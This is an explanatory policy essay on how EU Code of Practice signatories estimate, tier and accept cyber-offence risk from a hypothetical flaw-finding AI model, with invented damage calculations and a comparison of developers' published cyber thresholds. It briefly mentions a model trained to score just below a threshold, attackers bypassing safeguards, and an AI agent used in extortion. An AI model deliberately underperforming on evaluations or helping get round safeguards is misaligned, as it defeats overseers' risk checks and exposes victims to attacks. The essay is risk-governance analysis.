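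A range with no defenders can overstate the danger, since a real security team might notice the attack halfway through and disconnect the affected machines. It can also understate the danger, because the gangs in the invented scenario only need help with the part they find hardest, and a model that fails the full exercise could still provide it. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do when they combine a model's output with the tools they already have.

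These tests omit some of what matters. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for a model's ability to trick people, which is how many attacks begin, so they had to use scores on unrelated technical tasks instead. Benchmarks also can't show how many criminals will start using a model or what their victims will lose.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled study that compares the results of participants with and without access to the model. The Code lists such studies among its examples of evaluation methods. However, they are expensive, and their participants will not include foreign intelligence services.

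### An invented estimate

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model the risk, which means setting out the pathways by which the model could lead to harm. For the extortion scenario, the simplest numerical model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

All the figures that follow are invented. Before the model's release, 40 groups each make 5 attempts a year. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, at a cost of €50 million each:

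40 × 5 × 0.02 × €50 million = 4 × €50 million = €200 million

With the model, the developer expects 120 groups, 10 attempts each and a success rate of 4 per cent:

120 × 10 × 0.04 × €50 million = 48 × €50 million = €2.4 billion

Total damage grows twelvefold, although no single input more than triples. The average attack causes €50 million in damage, which is no more than before and far below the $1 billion harm figure in some US state laws.

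Tests can help the developer roughly estimate the success rate. The number of groups is a guess about how criminals will behave. The table shows how the risk estimate changes when the developer changes its assumptions.

| Assumption | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Damage per success | Successes per year | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 40 | 5 | 2% | €50m | 4 | €200m |
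| With the model | 120 | 10 | 4% | €50m | 48 | €2.4bn |
| No new groups join in | 40 | 10 | 4% | €50m | 16 | €800m |
| The model does not improve the success rate | 120 | 10 | 2% | €50m | 24 | €1.2bn |
| Better defences cut the success rate to 1% | 120 | 10 | 1% | €50m | 12 | €600m |
| The groups turn to smaller victims | 120 | 10 | 4% | €10m | 48 | €480m |
| Criminals take up the model faster | 200 | 15 | 6% | €50m | 180 | €9bn |

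In the row with better defences, each attempt is half as likely to succeed as before the model existed, but the damage is three times as high because there are six times as many attempts. A developer that measured only the success rate would miss the increase in damage.

Luck matters much less than the inputs. If the inputs were exactly right and each attack succeeded or failed independently, there would be between about 35 and 61 successes in 19 years out of 20, or roughly €1.7 billion to €3.1 billion in damage. But suppose that each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be as low as €150 million or as high as €38.4 billion. Independent errors partly cancel out, and by the usual rule for combining them in a product, the overall uncertainty would be a factor of

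2^√4 = 4

That gives a range of €600 million to €9.6 billion. Even this range may be too narrow, because a team that overrates its model is likely to overestimate the number of groups, their attempts and their success rate all at once.

### What published models have found

The report by Murray and colleagues is among the most detailed published attempts to do this with real data. It uses the same four quantities, but splits the chance of success into the separate steps an attacker has to complete, which it takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the model of ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine steps can fail. The most likely success rate for each is between 50 and 90 per cent, and together they give a 6.4 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. Without AI, the yearly damage comes to

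10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The inputs are very uncertain. The most likely number of groups is 10, but the plausible range is 1 to 40. The plausible range for attempts per group is 75 to 500. Together, these ranges imply between 75 and 20,000 such attacks a year worldwide.

To account for AI, the researchers asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had done this for a single step of one scenario, but the new report covered nine whole scenarios, which required thousands of estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through the ransomware scenario. For the full set, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A computer simulation then drew values from the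 estimates many thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

For the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025, the simulation gave a 5th percentile of $8.8 million a year and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion, with a most likely value near $103 million. With AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the same percentiles were $30 million and $2.9 billion, and the most likely value was $196 million. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from these figures would be wrong, because the baseline is a simple product of most likely values and the figures come from simulations. The human experts' estimates of the increases in this scenario were much larger than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

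With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by top state units and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers say these estimates fell partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The second reason is a flaw in the method, so a developer should not cite these results as evidence that AI makes espionage harder.

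Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their risk models count only economic harm, leave out new defences and safeguards, and may not capture rare, extreme losses well. They also predate the 2026 jump in cyber capabilities, so the estimates for AI that solves every task probably fit the flaw-finding model better.

Both this report and the Berkeley paper use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each link shows how one affects the probability of another. The developer can update an estimate without starting again. For example, if the flaw-finding model does better than expected on a cyber range, the developer enters the result, and the chance of success and the expected damage are recalculated. Jackson and colleagues recommend weighting experts' opinions by confidence and updating them as field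 data arrive. They illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, narrowed the plausible estimates of the baseline, worldwide cybercrime damage, which had differed by several orders of magnitude. An update in March 2026 set out how much AI uplift it would take to add $1 billion or $10 billion. However, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* warns that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, an extra $2 billion is 0.4 per cent of the total, which is easily hidden by unreported attacks and changing definitions. Crime statistics alone will therefore rarely prove a developer's estimate wrong, even years after a model's release.

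### A word, a matrix or a number

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm but allows almost any format. The Code's three examples are a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high"; and a matrix in figures, "X-Y%" with "X-Y EUR damage". The drafters thus expected some signatories to estimate damage in euros, but they used placeholders instead of giving amounts.

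In the invented example, the developer could write "high", or "probability: likely" with "impact: high", or "€600 million to €9.6 billion a year". A developer that expected €800 million might also write "high", as might one that feared a single attack costing €2.4 billion. If all three wrote only "high", the AI Office could not distinguish their estimates.

A developer that gives its risk estimate only as "moderate" must still include in the Model Report the results of its risk modelling, the relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Its methods must also be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. If quantitative modelling becomes the forefront for cyber risk, a developer will struggle to defend "moderate" without numbers, even though the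 Code lists the word as an acceptable format.

Those who do want to give figures get little help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the Code's examples and points out a lack of specific guidance on how to present estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty. A risk may also involve several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. If the same gangs appear in the developer's scenarios for attacks on manufacturers and on hospitals, adding the two totals will count some of their attacks twice.

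### Whether to require figures

One argument for requiring numbers is that capability tests do not estimate harm. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes this kind of modelling, argues that capabilities are only the source of harm. A company that never estimates the harm cannot know whether its safeguards reduce it enough. Jackson and colleagues add that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" let a company move the boundary as its models improve.

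Numbers also make disagreements easier to find, as Murray and colleagues argue. An expert who thinks an estimate of €2.4 billion is absurd can point to the 120 groups, but would first have to ask what a rating of "high" means before disputing it. The nuclear and aviation industries moved from qualitative to quantitative methods over decades, and their early estimates were poor too.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits because attackers, unlike valves, respond to profit. A comment on the LessWrong post makes a similar objection to multiplying the quantities. The number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack pays well, and defenders respond in turn, so the inputs depend on one another. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. The commenter is right about the dependence, which the invented example ignores. But experts asked for a total still have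 to make assumptions about attackers and defenders, and nobody else can see those assumptions.

A more serious worry is that a developer could choose assumptions that produce a low figure, as it could under a harm threshold. Every row in the table is defensible, and without good crime data the AI Office would struggle to show that the developer had chosen wrongly.

A total can also mislead without a comparison. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that attacks involving AI already far exceed the $20 billion a year that the study treats as catastrophic. If that is right, the yearly total doesn't show whether one more model is acceptable, and the developer has to estimate what its own model adds. That estimate still leaves out the benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the ability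 to find flaws also helps defenders fix them first, and GovAI thinks the net effect of AI on cybercrime could even be beneficial.

These are good reasons not to treat a single figure as a pass mark, but much weaker reasons to let a developer keep its assumptions vague. For cyber offence, the Code could reasonably require developers to give a range for each input and repeat the calculation as if the model did not exist, while leaving the final judgement qualitative. The AI Office would then know, for example, whether a developer had expected 40 groups to use the model or 120.

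## Setting cyber risk tiers

The developer can now describe the risk from its flaw-finding model in words or numbers. To decide what to do next, it needs the risk tiers in its Framework, which link levels of risk to safeguards. Each signatory writes its own tiers, so the same model could be in the top tier at one company and below the lowest at another.

### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must define its cyber tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

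A capability is something the model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing a program that exploits it. A forecast of the damage criminals might then cause is a risk estimate. A signatory may add risk estimates or the model's propensities (what it tends to do) to a tier, but may not use them in place of capabilities. A tier that consisted only of "€1 billion in damage" would break this rule. A developer that wants to include a harm figure could write "finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software, with expected damage above €1 billion a year".

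One practical reason to put capabilities first is that testers can check them before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes risk thresholds as the more direct measure but hard to apply reliably, and finds that most companies use capability thresholds for cyber. The drawback is that a capability tier stays the same when the danger changes. In the invented estimates for the extortion scenario, yearly damage was €600 million if defences improved and €9 billion if criminals adopted the model quickly, though the model's tier could be the same in both cases.

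Measure 4.1 does not specify a unit or degree of precision for "measurable". The share of hacking challenges a model solves clearly qualifies. A panel's verdict that a model gives attackers "significant" help is a measurement only in a loose sense, because another panel could reach a different verdict from the same results.

Because one tier must be out of the model's reach, the developer always has a written description of a worse risk than the model currently poses. If the flaw-finding model reaches the highest tier, the developer must write a higher one. The developer could cheat by writing an absurd tier that no model is likely to reach soon, such as "blacks out the whole continent unaided", but the measure requires "appropriate" tiers, so the AI Office would have good grounds to object.

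A signatory must use tiers for cyber offence and the other three specified risks. For other systemic risks, it can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The measure gives no reason for the difference. Tiers suit cyber offence fairly well, because hacking tasks range from trivial to extremely hard and testers can see whether a model completes them. It is less obvious how to define capability tiers for a risk such as invasions of privacy.

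### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also use its best efforts to gather information for these forecasts after a model's release. Under the Code's recitals, what signatories tell the AI Office about future developments is subject to change, so a wrong forecast is probably not a breach in itself.

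Suppose the developer measures cyber skill by the length of the tasks a model can do, meaning the time a human expert would need for challenges that the model solves half the time. The flaw-finding model is at 10 hours and the next tier starts at 40. The length has to double twice:

months until the next tier = doubling time × log₂(40 ÷ 10) = doubling time × 2

If the length doubles every four months, the developer will reach the tier in 8 months, and if it doubles every seven months, in 14. The developer could report "8 to 14 months" and show the past results behind both doubling times. These numbers are invented, but the developer can do this calculation only because the tier is defined by a number.

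The forecast is useful because developers need some safeguards before they start building a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample that this research organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, requires strong protection against theft of the weights before development begins. A developer that doesn't anticipate its model's capabilities will discover too late that it needed this protection.

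The Code also lets signatories use aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates they produce with other developers. Pooling makes sense because each company sees only its own progress and may be too optimistic or too cautious about it. But the companies would have to be forecasting the same event. If one company's next tier starts at 40-hour tasks and another's at "severe" harm, the average of their forecast dates has no clear meaning.

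### The tiers developers have published

Two of the large signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and the document that California's frontier AI law requires. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The Frontier Compliance Framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and several other risks.

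Google has a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A member of GovAI's team tentatively welcomed this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) and thought the other two companies' separate compliance documents unnecessary. One document is easier for outsiders to follow, but a company with two can set itself stricter rules in the voluntary one without making them legal commitments.

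The table compares the published cyber tiers. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic use the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. Anthropic's entry comes from its voluntary policy, so the AI Office would not judge the company by that wording.

| Developer and document | Cyber tiers | How the developer measures them | What a tier triggers | The developer's own harm figure |
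|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | **Tier 1:** help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods. **Tier 2:** substantial uplift to small organisations by removing bottlenecks, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. **Tier 3:** working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Automated tests with score levels set in advance, then expert testing and an overall judgement | Safeguards in proportion to the risk | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
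| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | **Cyber uplift level 1:** enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Early warning tests, with an alert threshold set slightly below the level | A written safety argument and internal review before wider release; stronger protection of the weights | None; "severe" has no figure |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, as of January 2026 | **Low:** gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. **Medium:** partly automates separate tasks for low-skilled attackers. **High:** meaningful uplift to low-to-medium-skilled attackers in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. **Critical:** meaningful uplift to low-skilled attackers in finding and exploiting major flaws, or novel strategies for experts against hardened targets | Has cited SecBench,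 a set of security questions | Further assessment or safeguards | None in the tiers |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of January 2026 | **One threshold:** material uplift, beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Has cited Cybench and three other benchmarks | Further assessment or safeguards | None in the threshold |
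| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary), as of January 2026 | **One threshold:** significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains or complex malware | Has cited Cybench and CyberGym, among others | Further assessment or safeguards | None in the threshold |

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on a different kind of test. The company would release a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders could check that fairly easily, but it measures how well the safeguards work, so it could not serve by itself as a tier under Measure 4.1. Mistral AI appears neither in the Forum's list, which covers only the Forum's members, nor among the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). If Mistral has a model with systemic risk,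 the AI Office must receive its tiers in full, whether or not the public sees them.

The companies differ on which attackers they worry about. Amazon's threshold covers only one of the two forms of uplift in the Code's clause, lower barriers to entry, and its moderately skilled attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. The flaw-finding model would not reach that threshold if it made a military hacking unit ten times faster but was too difficult for anyone else to use. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical tier, which mentions experts, is an exception.

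Amazon and Google also use different baselines. Amazon counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, whereas Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. Suppose a free model already finds 80 per cent of the flaws that the flaw-finding model can find. Amazon would count roughly the remaining fifth as uplift, while Google would count everything that AI adds. Google's baseline is better for a tier because it does not change each time a competitor releases something. Google can still take competitors' models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

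### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI still defines severe harm by deaths and money, but the amounts differ between documents. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, severe harm meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For legal compliance, OpenAI now uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, close to the figures in California's law. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

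The lower figure, $1 billion, comes after the word "including", so it is an example of severe harm and OpenAI can count other cases. It does not appear in any of the three cyber tiers, and OpenAI does not show how a Tier 2 model would cause a loss that large. The figure also applies to single incidents. In the invented extortion scenario, yearly damage came to €2.4 billion but no single attack came near $1 billion, so a developer that treated the figure as a minimum would miss the whole scenario.

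OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, is broad enough to include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" that use known methods. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations with an AI agent might have needed no more than a Tier 1 model. This does not make the tier wrong, since attackers can run such campaigns with older tools, but a Tier 1 model can still contribute to the kind of attack that the Code's clause was written for.

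### Could an outsider tell whether a model has reached a tier?

Suppose an independent evaluator receives the flaw-finding model's complete results (all figures here are invented). The model solved 60 per cent of the challenges that take an expert eight hours. It took over a simulated company network, with no active defenders, in seven of ten attempts. It also found twelve unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working exploits for five of them.

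Google's level is the harder one to apply because the *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no figures for what counts as "sufficient" uplift, a "high impact" attack or "severe" harm. Given the same test results and the estimate of €2.4 billion, an evaluator who took "severe" to mean €1 billion a year could conclude that the model had reached the level, while one who took it to mean €100 billion would conclude that it had not.

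Google's alert thresholds could be more precise, since they may draw on evaluation results, but the document gives no values for them either. If a model crosses one and Google judges that its capabilities are still far from the capability level and the risks are acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether Google raised the threshold for that reason or because a release was due. The GovAI team member made a similar complaint about Google's biological and chemical thresholds, where only the words "significant" and "severe" separate two levels, and criticised the document's reliance on internal judgement.

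OpenAI's Tier 2 is easier for the evaluator to apply. A model meets one of its conditions by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and five working exploits for unknown flaws in popular software look like good evidence of that. The simulated network test is weaker evidence for the alternative condition, automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", because nobody was defending the network. The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on security best practice, so two evaluators might also disagree about what is reasonably hardened. They could also disagree about whether the uplift to small organisations is "substantial".

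Still, the evaluator could say that the model had probably reached Tier 2, and OpenAI would struggle to argue otherwise. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had. If it did so consistently, an outside evaluator would only have to show serious doubt that the model was below the threshold. The evaluator would be less sure about a model near the boundary. OpenAI makes an overall judgement from all the evidence, so a high score on its automated tests does not by itself establish that a model has reached a tier.

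Microsoft's High and Critical tiers both depend on "meaningful uplift", and both can involve low-skilled attackers who exploit serious flaws, so the evaluator could plausibly put the flaw-finding model in either.

Meta, which has not signed the Code, has a more testable threshold. Its first cyber threshold is the end-to-end automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, for example with every security update installed and multi-factor authentication enabled. An evaluator could build such a network and have the model attack it. Someone would still have to decide how many attempts the model gets and whether one success in fifty is enough.

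### Rewriting a vague tier

METR's sample has two cyber tiers. A model reaches tier 1 when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For tier 2, the challenges would take 40 hours. The August 2025 version had only the eight-hour tier, so a developer whose model had already reached it would have needed another tier to satisfy the Code. The November 2025 version added the 40-hour tier.

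At tier 1, the hypothetical developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitors for misuse and filters harmful requests. At tier 2, it restricts those capabilities to highly vetted users and presumes it should not publish the weights. METR does not recommend these tiers as they stand and warns that the safeguards may be insufficient.

The 50 per cent standard is easy to misread as a high bar. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's success falls with the length of the task like this:

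chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model exactly at tier 1, with *h* at eight hours, solves 80 per cent of two-hour challenges and 50 per cent of eight-hour ones. It also solves 17 per cent of 40-hour challenges, or one in six. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts at such a challenge, the chance of at least one success is

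1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason and a failed break-in may alert the victim. But an attacker can search a downloaded copy of a program for flaws without alerting anyone, so a tier based on one attempt per challenge could seriously understate what a patient attacker would achieve with the flaw-finding model.

METR's cyber tiers are about automation, and METR notes that a developer may need other tiers for uplift to novices or experts. A measurable replacement for Google's level could therefore combine the two. In this invented version, a model reaches the tier if, with its safeguards off and with tools that a ten-person criminal group could buy, it meets either condition:

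- It solves at least half of 100 unpublished attack challenges that take a median expert eight hours, with up to ten attempts at each.
- In a controlled study on a defended cyber range, teams with ordinary IT training complete at least twice as many intrusions with the model as similar teams do with the best models of January 2026.

An outsider with the results could apply both conditions without asking what "sufficient" means. The flaw-finding model scored 60 per cent on eight-hour challenges, which would put it in the tier if the evaluator obtained that score under these rules. The fixed date in the second condition prevents the baseline from rising with every release. Doubling the number of intrusions matches the extortion scenario's assumed rise in the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent, so the tier has some connection to the estimate of harm.

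The developer would have to allow for chance in the test scores. With 100 challenges, a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. To avoid missing such a model, the developer could act at a score of 40 per cent, as part of the safety margin that the Code requires. It should probably not add a minimum damage estimate as a third condition, because a developer could then discount a high test score by assuming that few criminals would use the model.

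Numerical thresholds have their own problems. Challenges can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, and models eventually do so well on a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish between them. A developer could also train its model to score just below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several evaluations and other evidence, because a single test is rarely conclusive. That advice is compatible with a measurable tier if developers can use other evidence to place a model in the tier, but not to exclude one that meets either condition.

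### How independent assessors have scored the frameworks

Outside assessments suggest that vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using practices that already existed. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

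The scores don't measure compliance with the Code, because a criterion borrowed from aviation or nuclear power can be stricter than Measure 4.1, which allows a signatory to express its tolerance in words. The study also predates OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and version 3.1 of Google's document, so the percentages may no longer be fair to either company. However, the wording of Google's single cyber level in version 3.1 is the same as the Forum recorded in January 2026.

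The Future of Life Institute compared developers' policies with the Code more directly. It used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 of May 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, version 3.0 of Google's framework from September 2025, Meta's framework of July 2025 and xAI's of August 2025. It listed no equivalent documents for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It therefore examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies rather than the compliance documents that followed.

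The Institute summarises Measure 4.1 as a duty to establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which is slightly stronger than the final Code. The Code requires a signatory's risk tiers to be measurable, but allows the signatory to combine them with other criteria, including qualitative ones, when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

### Should developers write their own tiers?

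The best argument for the Code's approach is CSET's point about early commitment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same point. Developers also know their models best, and cyber capabilities have changed so quickly that a tier the Commission fixed in 2025 might already be useless.

It is also unclear whether a regulator could write better tiers. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought the limits of current evaluations made capability thresholds hard to set and assess. If a common tier relied on a test that turned out to be flawed, every signatory would repeat the mistake. When signatories use different approaches, the AI Office can at least see which ones work.

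A commitment binds a company only if others can tell when the company has broken it. A developer that promises to act at "meaningful uplift" keeps nearly all of its discretion, because it will decide what is meaningful once it has the results. It can also change the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the latest version of Anthropic's voluntary policy as its most significant update yet. The old policy set capability levels and the safeguards that each required. A signatory can also rewrite the tiers in its Framework, although it must record how and why in a changelog and show the AI Office the new text. That should discourage quiet changes, but it will not stop a company from replacing one vague tier with another.

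Competition also discourages strict tiers, because a developer with a strict, measurable tier may have to delay a release while a competitor with an equally capable model and a more loosely worded tier goes ahead. The only reason the Code gives either company to write the stricter tier is that the AI Office might find the looser one inadequate.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, wants to standardise risk tiers. It argues that quantitative tiers clarify how hazardous capabilities relate to expected harm, and that systematic qualitative modelling should be used where quantification fails. Full standardisation may be premature for cyber offence because the harm is so hard to estimate. A common scale for capabilities is more realistic. The AI Office could ask every signatory to report results on the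 same kind of timed challenges and to state where on that scale each of its tiers begins. Signatories would still choose those points themselves. Forecasts would then refer to comparable events, and a company that set its tier at 40 hours would have to explain why it differed from another company's tier of eight hours.

A common scale would also help defenders. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* thought that companies should announce publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. A hospital's security team can do little with an announcement that a model has reached "Cyber uplift level 1", but it would have a reason to install its security updates right away if it learned that the model can complete a week of an expert's work in half of its attempts.

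## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the flaw-finding model reaches the middle of three cyber tiers in the developer's Framework. Whether the developer may release it also depends on who would get access and how well the safeguards work. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not define an acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to write its own rule for what to decide at each tier.

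### From a tier to a decision

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must describe how it will use its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that the risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might let anyone buy a tier 1 model with ordinary misuse filters, require a tier 2 model to have safeguards strong enough to keep the added damage below a limit, and keep a tier 3 model in-house. Justifying these rules is harder than writing them down, because the developer has to argue from its scenarios and tests that ordinary filters are enough for tier 1 and that the limit for tier 2 is sensible.

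The signatory decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and then whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. A model could fall just within the limits for cyber offence and for loss of control and still be unacceptable overall, especially since a model that is good at hacking may be harder to contain. The Code includes no method for combining the risks.

### The safety margin

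When a signatory applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, for tests that understate what it can do, and for safeguards that attackers get around. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a developer whose last estimates were too low should use a wider margin. The Code otherwise requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

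The invented extortion scenario shows how much a margin can matter. Yearly damage was €200 million without the model and €2.4 billion with it, so unrestricted access adds €2.2 billion. Suppose the safeguards prevent 95 per cent of that increase and the developer's limit for tier 2 is €400 million of added damage a year:

€2.2 billion × 0.05 = €110 million

The model passes easily. Now the developer adds 50 per cent for later capability gains and another 50 per cent for weak testing:

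€2.2 billion × 1.5 × 1.5 = €4.95 billion

It also assumes that once a year attackers will find a way around all the safeguards, and that it will need a month to stop them:

€4.95 billion × (11/12 × 0.05 + 1/12) ≈ €640 million

With the margin included, the model fails. Better filters alone would not be enough for it to pass. Even if they prevented 99 per cent of the increase, the total would still be about €460 million, because most of the damage comes from the one month without protection. If the developer could shorten that period to 11 days, the total would fall to about €390 million and the model would pass.

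A signatory that describes risk in words rather than numbers can also build in a safety margin, for example by treating a model that scores close to a tier boundary as if it had crossed it. But it would have more trouble noticing that its response time mattered more than its filters.

### What the developer may do if the risk is too high

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a duty to make "go/no-go decisions", which is a little too binary because the signatory can also restrict the release, for instance through licence terms or limits on use. It may have to withdraw or recall a model that is already on sale. It must repeat the assessment after adding safeguards, so it cannot simply install a new filter and go ahead without checking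 the result. The same duties apply if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

The rule also covers development and use, so keeping a dangerous model off the market is not enough. Staff could still misuse it, or a thief could copy it.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate to how the developer distributes the model, and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". For the flaw-finding model, the relevant examples in the Code are filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first, then widening access if monitoring goes well. These safeguards work much better when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, its filters no longer apply, users can undo the refusals with further training, and the developer cannot in practice recall the model.

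The Code requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more the release decision depends on it (Appendix 3.3), but it does not specify how long a filter has to withstand expert attack. A basic test of the filters may be enough if the developer would sell the flaw-finding model without them, but if they are the only reason the risk is acceptable, the developer has to find out how a skilled attacker would get past them.

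### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory can skip some of this work for a model that is no riskier than an older one, called the safe reference model. The older model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, including a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know the older model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

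The new model needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies for every systemic risk, the signatory is also exempt from the six-monthly Model Report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. If the older model later loses its status as a reference, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The flaw-finding model is too capable to qualify, although a smaller, cheaper version of it might. A signatory may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, so if each new model is compared only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large one without any outside test. The Code is unclear on whether a model that had no outside test can serve as a reference. The safer reading is that it cannot, so that every model is compared with one that outsiders have tested.

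### Defending the decision in the Model Report

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory's justification in the Model Report must cover the safety margins. The signatory must also explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators or others influenced that decision. Elsewhere in the report, it compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at its full capability, and describes the safeguards' limitations. The AI Office may let a signatory submit the complete report up to 15 business days late, but the justification must still arrive on time in an interim report.

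The most useful requirement may be that the signatory list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the extortion example, these would include a bypass that stays open for more than 11 days and evidence that far more than 120 groups were using the model. If such a condition occurs, the signatory must update the report and repeat the full assessment. If it had written only "if the risk increases materially", neither the AI Office nor its own staff would know when the condition had been met.

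### Three releases in 2026

The public does not see full Model Reports, so the best evidence of how developers reason comes from their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. System cards have a different purpose from Model Reports, so a gap in a system card does not show a breach of the Code.

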